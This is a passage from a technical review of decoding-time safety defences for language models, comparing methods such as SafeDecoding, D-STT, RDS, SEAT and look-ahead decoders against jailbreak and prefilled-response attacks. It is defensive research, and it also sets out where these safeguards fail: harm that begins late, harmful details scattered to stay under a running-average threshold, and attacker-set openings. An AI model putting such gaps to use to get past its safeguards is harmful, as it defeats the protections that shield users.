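With exact values, the filter rejects every candidate token only at the first step, when every opening falls below the threshold, but with estimates this can happen at any step. For example, if the estimate lags one token behind and c = .5, both openings pass, but after A both C and D score .30 and fail, even though D is harmless.

Einbinder and colleagues' system can also miss acceptable tokens because it samples candidates instead of evaluating the whole vocabulary. It draws one token from the model and, if that fails, up to 39 more, and uses the first that passes. If acceptable tokens have a total probability of 1%, all 40 draws fail about two thirds of the time. The system then continues the response with the candidate that has the highest estimated value, and the safety floor no longer applies.

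A prefix with a low value can still lead to a safe response. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) treats safety as a control problem and defines the safe set as the states from which some policy could still avoid failure. Prefix A is in this set because D is available, even though the model on its own chooses D only 30% of the time. A dead end is outside the set and has a value of zero. A filter that relies on V alone can therefore reject a prefix that it could have steered to a safe ending.

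### Tests of value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on two open models from 2024, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one from 2026, gemma-4-E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets for research on harmful responses. To estimate the value, they trained a small network on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token. They used 5,000 training prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled each response as safe or unsafe.

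On HH-RLHF, with up to 40 candidates per token, changing the threshold improved one quality but worsened another. Without the filter, 84% of responses were harmless.

| Target rate of false interventions (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to unfiltered response | Fallback rate | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 65.4 |
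| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% | 44.7 |

At the strictest limit on false interventions, 5%, the filter made responses no safer on HH-RLHF or on BeaverTails, where 86.5% were harmless with the filter and 86% without it. The filter changed about 17% of the HH-RLHF responses, and safe responses can account for only about four of those percentage points. Most of the changed responses would therefore have been harmful without the filter, and many apparently stayed harmful after the change. The paper also lists cases where the filter made the response less safe. In one, the unfiltered model refused to discuss how to make a weapon, while the filtered response started with the same refusal and then began to describe the weapon.

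Einbinder and colleagues saw clear gains only when they let the filter interfere with a quarter to two thirds of safe responses. The measured rate of false interventions was close to the target, as the calibration theorem predicts. The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret, because they told the judge to count refusals of harmful requests as unhelpful.

The baselines for value-filtered decoding were ARGS, CARDS (a rejection-sampling method), and Controlled Decoding (which approximates the Gibbs policy). All of them used the same value estimates. Value-filtered decoding kept responses closer to the unfiltered ones than any baseline did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it had no advantage in combining safety with helpfulness.

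Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the value estimates at each step. Across the three datasets and five noise levels, including no noise, the filter produced a higher share of harmless responses than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. On HH-RLHF with the strongest noise, 94.5% of the filter's responses were harmless, compared with 89.0% for Controlled Decoding. But to match the two methods' estimated value constraints, the researchers ran Controlled Decoding at λ = .2, the weakest setting in the study, and the filter with false-intervention targets of 45%, 65% or 85%, depending on the dataset. Because these targets are high, the comparison gives little evidence of how the filter would perform under a strict limit on false interventions.

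Two features of the experiments limit how far the safety gains generalise. The same judge labelled the training data and graded the results, so the filter could have learned the judge's mistakes, although the researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 sampled cases. The value network predicted the outcome about as well from the first quarter of a response as from the last, which suggests that these datasets contain little harm that begins late in a response. The network's probabilities were less reliable than its rankings, with an average calibration error of 13 to 20 percentage points.

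### Backward reachable sets in hidden states

Engineers who design aircraft and autonomous vehicles use a related idea, the backward reachable tube: the set of states from which the system will enter a failure state within a given time, whatever the controls do. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply it to a language model's hidden states. Their value function is

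V(zₜ) = min ℓ(z_τ) over all steps τ from t to the end,

where zₜ is the hidden state at step t and ℓ is zero or negative once the text counts as a failure. A value of zero or less means that the response will fail at some point.

This value differs from a probability of safety because Karnik and Bansal assume greedy decoding, which gives each prefix only one continuation. They also compute it without any controls, so "inevitable" means that the model will cause harm if nothing intervenes. In the example, greedy decoding writes A and then C, so the prompt alone is already inside the tube, although ordinary sampling ends safely 54% of the time.

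Karnik and Bansal trained one network to predict whether a classifier trained on tweets would rate the text as offensive at any point, and another to predict only whether it would rate the finished text as offensive. On Llama2-7b, a model from 2023, the first network flagged 98.5% of offensive responses but also 25% of inoffensive ones. The second flagged 96% of offensive responses and 16% of inoffensive ones. About 14% of the model's responses to the BeaverTails prompts were offensive, so in 1,000 responses the first network would raise about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones, while the second would raise about as many false alarms as correct ones. The first network raised its alarm earlier, on average 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text.

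An alarm can also trigger a small change to the hidden state that steers the model towards a higher value. With the first network, steering made 73% of Llama2-7b's offensive responses inoffensive, as judged by the same classifier that had defined failure in training. In one listed success, the steered output was a question about how it would feel to be a snowstorm, instead of a disturbing question about sexual violence.

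## Experiments with decoders that check each token without looking ahead

A greedy safety check fails when a token that looks safe leads to harm. In models trained to refuse harmful requests, this happens less often at the start of a response than the example with openings A and B might suggest. A response that opens with "I cannot" usually stays a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" usually complies. The strongest argument for checks without look-ahead is that a decoder can therefore often change the outcome by changing one or two tokens, with almost no extra computation.

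### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of a response's first few tokens. They compared Gemma and Llama-2 models before and after safety training using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence was large at the first few positions and dropped sharply after them. Researchers call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

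Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, give three reasons why safety training mainly changes the opening of a reply. People tend to refuse at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. The usual training methods penalise a model for moving away from its original probabilities, which favours small changes. Finally, every later token depends on the opening, so changing the opening is often enough.

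Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker's prompt raises the probability of "Sure" as the first token to .9 and leaves .1 for "I". The response ends safely 5% of the time after "Sure" and 90% of the time after "I". The unprotected model is then safe with probability .9 × .05 + .1 × .9 = .135, and a decoder that always opens with "I" raises this to .90. But a response that already contains a paragraph of instructions is past the positions where training had most of its effect, and its safety value may be low whichever token comes next. The finding that training mostly affects early positions therefore supports using these defences at the start of a response, but also suggests that they may help less later.

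Safety training still has some effect after the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 for a standard method and 9.0 for one that trains in stages.

### Changing one or two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, combine the original model with an "expert", a copy that they fine-tuned on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each of the first two positions, the decoder goes down both models' rankings until they have at least five tokens in common. It then scores each shared token x as

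P(x) = p(x) + α × (p′(x) − p(x)),

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3. From the third token on, the original model continues alone.

With α = 1, the formula would return the expert's probabilities, so α = 3 moves the scores well past them. If the original model gives "Sure" .90 and "I" .05, and the expert gives them .10 and .85, "Sure" scores −1.50 and "I" scores 2.45. For a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, so the formula changes little.

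Xu and colleagues tested five open models of about seven billion parameters against six jailbreak attacks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. The attacks included automatically optimised text, prompts rewritten by another model and ready-made templates. On Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model with weak safety training, the attacks' success rates fell from 40–100% to 0–9%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, also from 2023, they fell from at most 32% to at most 4%.

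These rates come from searching responses for stock refusal phrases, and a response that contains one counts as safe whatever follows it. That is a weak test of a method that works by making such phrases more likely. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied. However, the improvement isn't just an artefact of the phrase search. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, and Vicuna's average score, which had ranged from 3.6 to 4.9 across the six attacks, fell to between 1.1 and 1.4.

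SafeDecoding has worked less well on newer models. When Gu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, eight attacks still succeeded 29% of the time on average, compared with 51% without a defence. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, also from 2024, SafeDecoding often ended the response immediately.

D-STT needs no expert model and changes only the first token. It uses 72 refusals collected from the model to count how often each opening token occurs. For every new request, the decoder samples the first token according to these frequencies and then generates normally. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, all 72 refusals opened with "I", so every response under D-STT does too, including answers to harmless questions. Strictly speaking, D-STT doesn't check any tokens, because it chooses the first one without regard to the request. It relies on the model to continue with "cannot" or "can" as appropriate.

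The average success rate across the eight attacks fell from 79% to 8% on Vicuna-7B, from 51% to 15% on Qwen2.5 and from 11% to 1% on Llama-2. The most resistant attack, which disguised the request as a different kind of task, still succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna, 38% on Qwen2.5 and 40% on Gemma-2. This may be because a model that doesn't detect that the request is harmful is unlikely to continue "I" with a refusal.

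Gu and colleagues also relied on refusal phrases, but two people reread 50 supposedly harmless responses per model and found no harmful continuation in any of them. In a further test against one attack on Vicuna, forcing the response to open with the neutral "Hi" cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 46%, while forcing a token drawn from refusals cut it to 6%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from disrupting the opening the attacker wanted, but much of it depends on which token is forced.

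On Llama-2, forcing one token lowered the average quality rating of harmless answers by about 1.5%, forcing two by 11%, and forcing four by 23.5%, with little gain in safety. Even a single forced token can interfere with tasks that need an exact format. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5's success rate fell from 72% to 63% and Gemma-2's from 59% to 52%, even after the researchers had removed the introductory sentences that the forced "I" produced. They call the loss extremely marginal, which is hard to accept for a drop of seven to nine percentage points.

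### When the opening is already harmful

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tested what happens when an attacker has already set the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of the response. Without a defence, Llama-2-7B produced harmful text in 33% to 35% of cases, and SafeDecoding left the rate in the same range. On Vicuna, the rate was 66% to 69% without a defence and 65% to 69% with SafeDecoding. A language model judged the responses, so the result doesn't depend on matching refusal phrases. This result is the clearest evidence that a method can do well against ordinary jailbreaks and still give almost no protection when an attacker has set the start of the response.

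Their own method, SSD, stays active throughout the response. It uses TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which they trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. TinyLlama drafts tokens for the larger model, as in speculative decoding. The decoder combines the two models' probabilities and, every seven tokens, calculates what share of them TinyLlama had drafted correctly. A high share suggests a harmless request, to which both models would respond similarly, so the decoder stays close to the larger model. A low share suggests that TinyLlama is drafting a refusal while the larger model complies. The decoder then gives TinyLlama more weight and considers the top candidates of either model, so that refusal tokens are available even if the larger model ranks them low.

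With preset openings, SSD reduced the harmful rate to between 4% and 10% on Llama-2-7B and to between 10% and 15% on Vicuna. On Llama-2-7B the rate rose steadily with the length of the opening, from 3.6% at 10 tokens to 9.7% at 40. SSD drafts tokens to speed up generation but doesn't judge where they lead, so it isn't look-ahead in the sense that matters for safety. Unlike SafeDecoding, it keeps a memory of recent disagreement and can act late in the response.

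Guidance from a much smaller model also lowered Llama-2-13B's score on a set of mathematical word problems from 32.3 to 26.5. Retraining the large model itself worked about as well as SSD on Llama-2-7B, but on Vicuna it left 21% to 27% of responses harmful and cut the mathematics score from 24.6 to 11.0.

In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use two small models, one ordinary and one fine-tuned for safety. The differences between the two models' probabilities indicate which tokens are safer, and the decoder applies those differences to the large model. In principle, this separates the effect of safety training from the small models' weaknesses. They report attack success rates near zero with little loss of helpfulness.

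### Checking every token

In *Root Defence Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024) began with a pilot experiment on whether a model's hidden states reveal that its own output is turning harmful. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and it separated the two groups well. They then applied it to the tokens that five open models generated in response.

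The classifier failed as a yes-or-no test of single tokens. It correctly labelled tokens from answers to harmless requests as harmless, but it also labelled tokens from answers that complied with harmful requests as harmless, and some tokens from refusals as harmful. It had learned to recognise harmful requests, and a model may represent a request as harmful more clearly when refusing it than when complying. The scores were still usable because, among responses to harmful requests, refusal tokens tended to score as more harmful than compliant ones.

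From this, Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model can't distinguish harmful tokens from harmless ones in one step but can do so over several. The failure of the single-step test matters for any greedy check. A guard that decides whether to stop a response needs a score with a reliable cut-off, which this classifier didn't provide, whereas a decoder that chooses among candidates for the same position only needs to rank them correctly.

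The evidence for the multi-step half of the claim is weaker. It consists mainly of plots of the first eight tokens, with one response per request and no comparison of error rates between one step and several. RDS, the method based on this claim, doesn't combine evidence across steps. It scores the model's most probable candidates at each position, picks one, and starts again at the next position. The formula picks the candidate with the highest score, which is consistent with the pilot, although the text describes this as preferring the least harmful token. Repeating the check helps because a later step can still correct an earlier one. When asked how to steal a car, a model using RDS began "The best way of stealing a car is" and continued with "not advisable". SafeDecoding would have stopped intervening after "The best".

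RDS reduced the average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 42% to 5% on Vicuna-7B, from 28% to 1% on Vicuna-13B, and from 9% or less to zero on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2. These requests didn't use jailbreak prompts, so the figures aren't comparable with those for SafeDecoding or D-STT. RDS also can't choose a safe token if none of the most probable candidates leads towards a refusal.

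A check that reads the hidden state at the latest token may also miss most of the model's information about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that hidden states at ordinary generated tokens separate harmful from harmless text much less clearly than hidden states at an inserted marker of the kind that normally opens the assistant's turn. At the marker, the separation improved as the response grew longer, so the model does accumulate information about harm as it writes.

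### Adding up risk across tokens

SEAT, the method of Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, does combine evidence across steps. A separate reward model with one billion parameters gives each candidate token a safety probability. The risk at step t, written Uₜ, is the total probability of the candidates, each weighted by its chance of being unsafe. SEAT then keeps a running average,

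Rₜ = ρ × Rₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) × Uₜ,

where ρ sets how much the past counts. It does this for four responses in parallel and refuses only if all four become too risky. Otherwise it returns the one with the best final score. The four responses give it some of the variety of beam search, but it scores only what is already written and the next token.

The average prevents one alarming word from ending a harmless answer. Suppose that ρ is .8, that the risk is normally .05, and that the system refuses when the average passes .5. In an answer about how to "kill" a computer process, the risk might jump to .9 for one token. The average rises only to .22 and then falls back. If the risk stays at .9, the average passes .5 at the fourth token. Averaging therefore reduces false interventions but delays intervention by a few tokens. The delay matters little here because SEAT doesn't choose which response to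 return until the end, which is also why it can't stream its output.

Tan and colleagues tested SEAT against four known attacks, which succeeded at most 6% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 8% on Llama-2-7B. They also tested versions of SEAT on Vicuna with parts removed. The most informative results come from two versions without SEAT's comparison across the four responses. The version that also lacked the running average refused 93% of the safe questions in XSTest, a test set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, while the version that kept the average refused 41%. Attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time without the average and at most 10% with it. These results are better evidence than the pilot plots that scores from several steps are more informative than a score from one step. However, the researchers didn't readjust the refusal threshold for each version, so some of the difference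 may come from a threshold that was too strict for unsmoothed scores.

### Refused questions and time per token

Most of these studies measure speed by the average token generation time ratio, which is the average time per token with the defence divided by the average time without it. A ratio of 1.03 means tokens take 3% longer on average. All the figures below are for Llama-2-7B-chat, and the refusal figures are for safe XSTest questions.

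| Method | Tokens it acts on | Refused without defence | Refused with defence | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding, as tested by Wang, Zhu and Cheng | First two | 26.8% | 65.6% | 1.03 |
| D-STT (Gu and colleagues) | First | 41.2% | 42.4% | 1.02 |
| RDS (Zeng and colleagues) | All | 64% | 64% | 0.43 |
| SSD (Wang, Zhu and Cheng) | All | 26.8% | 30.4% | 0.89 |
| SEAT (Tan and colleagues) | All | Not reported | 10% | Not reported |

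The unprotected model's refusal rate ranges from 26.8% to 64% across studies, although the model and test are nominally the same. The studies used different set-ups (Zeng and colleagues, for example, drew five responses per question), so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Even those depend on how the researchers count refusals. The SafeDecoding row comes from a search for refusal phrases. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng used a language model as the judge instead, the refusal rate rose only from 20.0% to 28.4%. Many of the extra responses that the phrase search counted as refusals apparently still answered the question.

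D-STT's small effect on Llama-2 doesn't hold for every model either. On Gemma-2 it raised refusals from 12.0% to 20.8%.

The ratios below one need care too, because RDS and SSD include a form of speculative decoding and the unprotected model ran without it. The ratios therefore combine the time added by the check with the time saved by speculative decoding. Zeng and colleagues also ran RDS without its accelerator, a small network that predicts each candidate's hidden state instead of computing it through the whole model. By their figures for tokens per second, each token then took 1.7 to 2.0 times as long as on the unprotected model, depending on the model. This is a better estimate of how much scoring several candidates at every position slows decoding. SecDecoding's reported speed-up of up to 1.5 times also relies on speculative decoding.

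Tan and colleagues report SEAT's time per response, which isn't the same measure. On harmless requests, SEAT took 31.4 seconds on average, against 22.8 for greedy decoding. On harmful ones it was slightly faster, at 22.7 seconds against 24.6, presumably because it often refused early. For a mixture with 70% harmless requests, SEAT took about 25% longer. SEAT generates its four responses in parallel, so the increase in elapsed time understates the extra computation.

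### Attackers who adapt and harm that begins late

Nearly all the attacks in these studies existed before the defence did. An attacker who knows how a defence works can design a prompt around it, but among the main studies, only Gu and colleagues report testing this directly. They optimised 20 prompts on the assumption that the attacker knew the first token was fixed, and none succeeded on any of the four models. With only 20 prompts, the true success rate on each model could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Gu and colleagues also optimised the prompts on Llama-2 alone and reused them on the other three models, so those three faced a weaker test.

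The choice of models also limits this evidence. Apart from the small 2024 models in the D-STT and RDS studies, most results come from Llama-2 and Vicuna models with at most 13 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues found that refusals from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all opened with "I", but they didn't test the defence on those models. The shared opening is weak evidence that forcing these models to start with "I" would have the same effect.

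The test requests also favour early checks. Almost all ask for something harmful, openly or in disguise, so the right response is to refuse at the start. None of the main experiments was designed to test harm that appears late in a response, as in the pesticide example. D-STT and SafeDecoding would have stopped acting long before such harm appeared. RDS, SSD and SEAT would still be running, but a running average can miss harmful details that are scattered. In the example with ρ = .8, if every fifth token had a risk of .9 and the rest .05, the average would never rise above about .30, and the system would let the whole response through.

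## Experiments with look-ahead and beam search, and what they cost

SafeDecoding, RDS and SEAT choose each token without generating any of the text that would follow it. A decoder with look-ahead can reject an opening like A in the earlier example, but the model then generates far more text than the user receives.

### The cost of looking ahead

Suppose a decoder compares the k most probable candidates at each position and continues each of them for d tokens before it chooses. For every token it keeps, the model makes one pass to find the candidates and kd passes to continue them. A response of T tokens therefore takes about

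T(1 + kd)

token computations. With T = 200, k = 5 and d = 20, that is 20,200 computations, compared with 200 for ordinary decoding. The candidates don't depend on each other, so the hardware can continue all five in parallel, but the tokens within each continuation must still come one after another. That leaves T(1 + d) = 4,200 sequential steps. A system that normally writes 50 tokens a second would need 84 seconds for the response instead of four.

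The formula leaves out the computation used to score the continuations, and it assumes that every token takes the same amount of computation and that each candidate has a single continuation. An exhaustive search would examine every continuation of each candidate. Their number is the vocabulary size to the power d, or about 10⁹⁴ for a vocabulary of 50,000 and d = 20. Practical look-ahead avoids this exponential growth by skipping almost all of these continuations, so it can miss harmful ones.

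### Look-ahead for required words

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding*, developed a look-ahead decoder for a task unrelated to safety, writing sentences that contain a given set of words. They took the idea from A\* search, a path-finding algorithm that ranks each partial path by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. Their decoder is a form of beam search that gives each candidate the score

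log P(text so far) + max h(continuation),

where h estimates how well a continuation will meet the requirements, and the maximum is over the continuations that the decoder has generated. For required words, h is higher when a missing word is more likely to appear within the next few tokens. In the paper's illustration, the sentence still has to include "snow". "Summer" is the more probable next word, but "snow" is more likely to follow "winter", so the decoder picks "winter".

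Lu and colleagues compared several ways of generating the continuations. Greedy look-ahead follows the single most probable path, while the beam and sampling versions explore several. With a fine-tuned GPT-2, a model from 2019, people rated the sentences 2.50 on a three-point scale without look-ahead, 2.59 with greedy look-ahead, 2.60 with beams and 2.58 with sampling. With a GPT-2 not fine-tuned for the task, greedy look-ahead raised the rating from 2.50 to 2.70. Lu and colleagues didn't try the other versions on that model because of the computation involved.

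Following one path per candidate was therefore enough for required words, but it is riskier for safety. Suppose the probability of the harmful C after A were .4 instead of .7. The most probable continuation of A would then be the harmless D, and greedy look-ahead would rate A as safe as B, although 40% of the responses that begin with A would end in harm. This matters if the system samples the next token instead of picking the most probable one. Kapoor and colleagues found this gap in real models, whose greedy responses were all harmless even though some other probable continuations were harmful.

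### Drafting the continuation with a smaller model

In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the computation look-ahead needs and tested their approach on harmful conversations. Their baseline is full look-ahead, in which the large model continues each of the k candidates greedily for d tokens, a reward model scores the results, and the decoder keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Letting a much smaller draft model write the continuations reduces the computation, but it still takes kd small-model tokens for every token of the response.

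Their main method, speculative look-ahead, starts with only one continuation. The draft model writes d tokens, and the large model verifies them as in speculative decoding. The decoder then computes an acceptance score, which is the share of drafted tokens that the large model accepted, and a reward score, which is the reward model's rating of the accepted text. Each score counts as high or low relative to a threshold, which gives four cases.

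If acceptance and reward are both high, the decoder commits all the accepted tokens. If acceptance is low, regardless of the reward, the large model generates up to b tokens. The decoder checks each of them with a drafted continuation and keeps them once the reward passes the threshold. If the reward stays too low, the decoder compares the k most probable candidates, using the draft model for the continuations. If acceptance is high but the reward is low, the large model is itself likely to generate the low-scoring text, so the decoder goes straight to comparing k candidates.

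Two details affect what the method can do for safety. When both scores are high, the decoder commits every token it has scored without examining anything beyond the last one, so the method works more like a check on short blocks of text than like look-ahead. When acceptance is high and the reward is low, the decoder discards the drafted tokens according to the paper's description, but in the pseudocode it keeps them and appends the newly chosen token, so the words that had just scored badly would stay in the prefix.

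### Results on harmful conversations

Nakshatri and colleagues used 2,000 test conversations from HH-RLHF in which a person tries to get a harmful answer. They set k to 3 and d to 5. They guided the decoders with a reward model and judged the responses with a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3. On 200 responses labelled by humans, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 94%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

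The table gives the share of harmless responses, with decoding time relative to greedy decoding in brackets. The last two columns use the smallest draft model in each family, and the times are calculated from the reported speed-ups.

| Large model | Greedy | Ordinary beam search | Full look-ahead | Draft model writes all continuations | Speculative look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 80.3% (1) | 68.8% (4.9) | 91.8% (14.7) | 89.7% (2.1) | 87.9% (1.2) |
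| Bloomz-7.1B | 72.1% (1) | 78.8% (4.9) | 87.6% (14.0) | 85.8% (5.0) | 82.2% (4.3) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 91.8% (1) | 91.8% (5.0) | 97.2% (15.4) | 97.3% (6.4) | 95.6% (2.9) |

Full look-ahead raised the share of harmless responses by 5 to 16 percentage points. Speculative look-ahead achieved about two thirds of that gain with between a twelfth and a third of the computation. For Qwen1.5, initially the safest of the three models, the share of harmful responses fell from 8.3% under greedy decoding to 4.5% with speculative look-ahead and 2.9% with full look-ahead.

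Full look-ahead took nearly as much computation as the formula predicts. With k = 3 and d = 5, the formula gives 16 computations per token, and the measured figure was 14.0 to 15.4. On a required-words task with d = 3, the formula gives 10, and the measured figure was 8.6 to 9.0. The measured figures are probably lower because continuations stop early when they reach the end of a response. Over both tasks, full look-ahead therefore took 8.62 to 15.35 times as much computation as greedy decoding. In the paper's abstract, the speculative method recovers a factor of 2.2 to 12.15, but its lowest factor in the results is 2.96. The 2.2 matches the figure for the simpler method, in which the draft model writes all the continuations.

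Ordinary beam search required about five times as much computation as greedy decoding and had no consistent effect on safety. It made OPT-13B less safe and Bloomz safer, and left Qwen1.5's safety unchanged.

These running-time estimates come from counting calls to each model and multiplying by the models' relative speeds, not from timing complete responses. They leave out the reward model, whose running time the researchers found negligible, and the researchers didn't test the method on a server that handles many requests at once. To keep the method fast, they took the ten fastest settings for each pair of models on a validation set and picked the best-performing of those. On the harmful conversations, this always led to a reward threshold of .05, the lowest value they tried. In the required-words task, the method was slower with a stricter threshold but met more of the requirements, so a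 stricter threshold might also make responses safer but slower to generate.

More importantly, they measured only whether a response was harmless, not whether it was useful. In one example, a user asks where to dump a list of waste that includes dead bodies. Bloomz answers "Yes, that's right" with greedy decoding and "No, I'm not" with speculative look-ahead. The second answer is harmless, but it doesn't make sense. All three models date from before 2025, and the test doesn't include attackers who adapt to the decoder. The success of a five-token look-ahead suggests that most of these responses turned safe or harmful near the start, where the model either refuses or complies.

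### Beams that take safety into account

Beam search can improve safety if the decoder ranks partial responses by more than their probability. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch and inserted a special harm marker at a random 5% of positions in each harmful passage of its training text. The marker never appears in safe text, so the model learns to predict it partway through harmful text.

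Their decoder, Safe Beam Search, uses this prediction at every step. It extends each beam by its N most probable tokens and computes, for each extended beam, the probability that the harm marker would come next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest marker probabilities and keeps the k most probable of the rest. Each candidate needs one extra pass through the model, so a response of T tokens takes about TkN passes, or 6,000 for 200 tokens with three beams and ten candidates each. The hardware can run all the candidates of one step in parallel, so the number of sequential steps remains about 200.

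Maini and colleagues call this a one-token look-ahead, but the marker can carry information from further ahead. Because it appears at random positions, it often comes before the harmful part of a passage. A model that learned the pattern perfectly would give the marker a probability of about .05 times the chance that the whole passage is harmful, given its beginning. The marker probability is then a learned forecast, much like a value function, but it predicts how web pages continue rather than how the model itself will continue.

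Discarding a fixed half of the candidates is a crude rule, because the decoder keeps half whether all of them lead to harm or none do. The rule has no threshold at which the decoder would stop or refuse, so it can't give a safety floor like the one in value-filtered decoding.

With the whole training programme, attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, measured after further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken a model's refusals. Changes to the training data alone, mainly rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals and moral education material, had already reduced the rate to 20.0%, so at most 12 of the 30 points can come from the marker and the decoder together. The decoder also needs a model that learned the marker early. When the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded about 30% of the time.

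ALIGNBEAM (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is a decoding method for existing models that developers have fine-tuned for a field such as medicine or finance. Such fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. The decoder averages the specialised model's next-token probabilities with those of a small safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The two models may split text into tokens differently, so the decoder first translates the small model's 50 most probable tokens into the specialised model's vocabulary.

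The decoder starts three beams from the three most probable first tokens and extends each to six tokens using the averaged probabilities. The specialised model then completes all three responses alone. A judge rates the harmfulness of each complete response from 1 to 5, and the system returns the one rated least harmful. The system compares the beams only after generation, so the method amounts to choosing among three complete responses with steered openings.

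On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, the average refusal rate of five models rose from 38% to 92%. On WildJailbreak, which includes longer prompts that disguise the request, it rose only from 19.5% to 21%. These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, but the benchmark's own judge also found little change on WildJailbreak. Chawla and colleagues attribute the weak result to harm that appears after the steered opening. With six steered tokens, a specialised mathematics model refused and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Steering 20 tokens made this less common but didn't eliminate it. All the safety tests stopped at 150 tokens, so they could not detect harm that began later.

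Most of the benefit came from steering the opening. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on AdvBench rose from 17.5% to 30.4% when the system only started three beams and let the judge choose. Adding three steered tokens raised them to 92.7%. When the researchers removed the judge from the complete system and returned the most probable beam, refusals rose slightly on AdvBench, from 94.4% to 97.9%, and from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest. The researchers count the XSTest refusals as refusals of harmless questions, but they list the set as having mixed labels, so some may be correct. Judging complete responses therefore added no protection against these attacks, though it may have prevented some false interventions. The complete system still doubled refusals, from 11% to 22%, on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

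With three beams, responses took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as without the defence, and about two thirds of that time went into completing the three responses. With one beam and no judge, they took about twice as long, and the method kept roughly 80% of the safety gain. Chawla and colleagues report that responses took 3.9 to 6.0 times as long with Llama Guard, but they ran it in the same three-response set-up. A service that runs a guard model once on one response should lose less time.

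### Waiting for the beams to agree

Beam search also delays the release of text. Any surviving beam could become the final response, so the system can safely release only the opening tokens that all of them share. If the surviving beams are "The safest way to do this" and "The safest option is", the user can see only "The safest". The shared part grows when the decoder discards the beams that differ from the rest. This happens irregularly, so the text arrives in bursts.

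In ALIGNBEAM, the three beams differ from the first token, so the system can't release anything until the judge has chosen one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average response took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3, and the user would see nothing during that time. A decoder that looks ahead from a single prefix can release tokens as it commits to them. In the example with 4,200 sequential steps, the user would start reading within half a second but then get only about 2.4 tokens a second.

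### Choosing among complete responses

The 20,200 token computations in that example could instead generate 101 complete responses of 200 tokens. Best-of-N selection samples N complete responses, scores each one and returns the best. With N = 20, it takes 4,000 token computations, or 200 sequential steps if the responses are generated in parallel. The scoring model reads each response to the end, so it can detect harm that appears late.

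Best-of-N can only return responses the model has already written. If an attack makes 95% of responses harmful, all 20 samples in a batch will be harmful 36% of the time. Token-by-token guidance has an advantage when safe responses are rare, as in the earlier twenty-step example.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compare the two approaches. Their method, LARA, starts with a reward model r that rates helpfulness and a cost model c that rates harm. It combines them into one score,

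r(x, y) − λ c(x, y),

for prompt x and response y. A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding harm. Developers usually set such a weight by trial and error. LARA derives it from a budget τ for the average cost, using 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 sampled responses each. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple binary search finds the smallest weight that meets the budget.

The guarantee applies to a Gibbs policy that reweights complete responses, instead of tokens, by exp((r − λc)/β), where β controls how far the policy may move from the original model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that at the right λ, this policy maximizes helpfulness, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, within the cost budget. If the budget requires λ to be above zero, the average cost is exactly τ.

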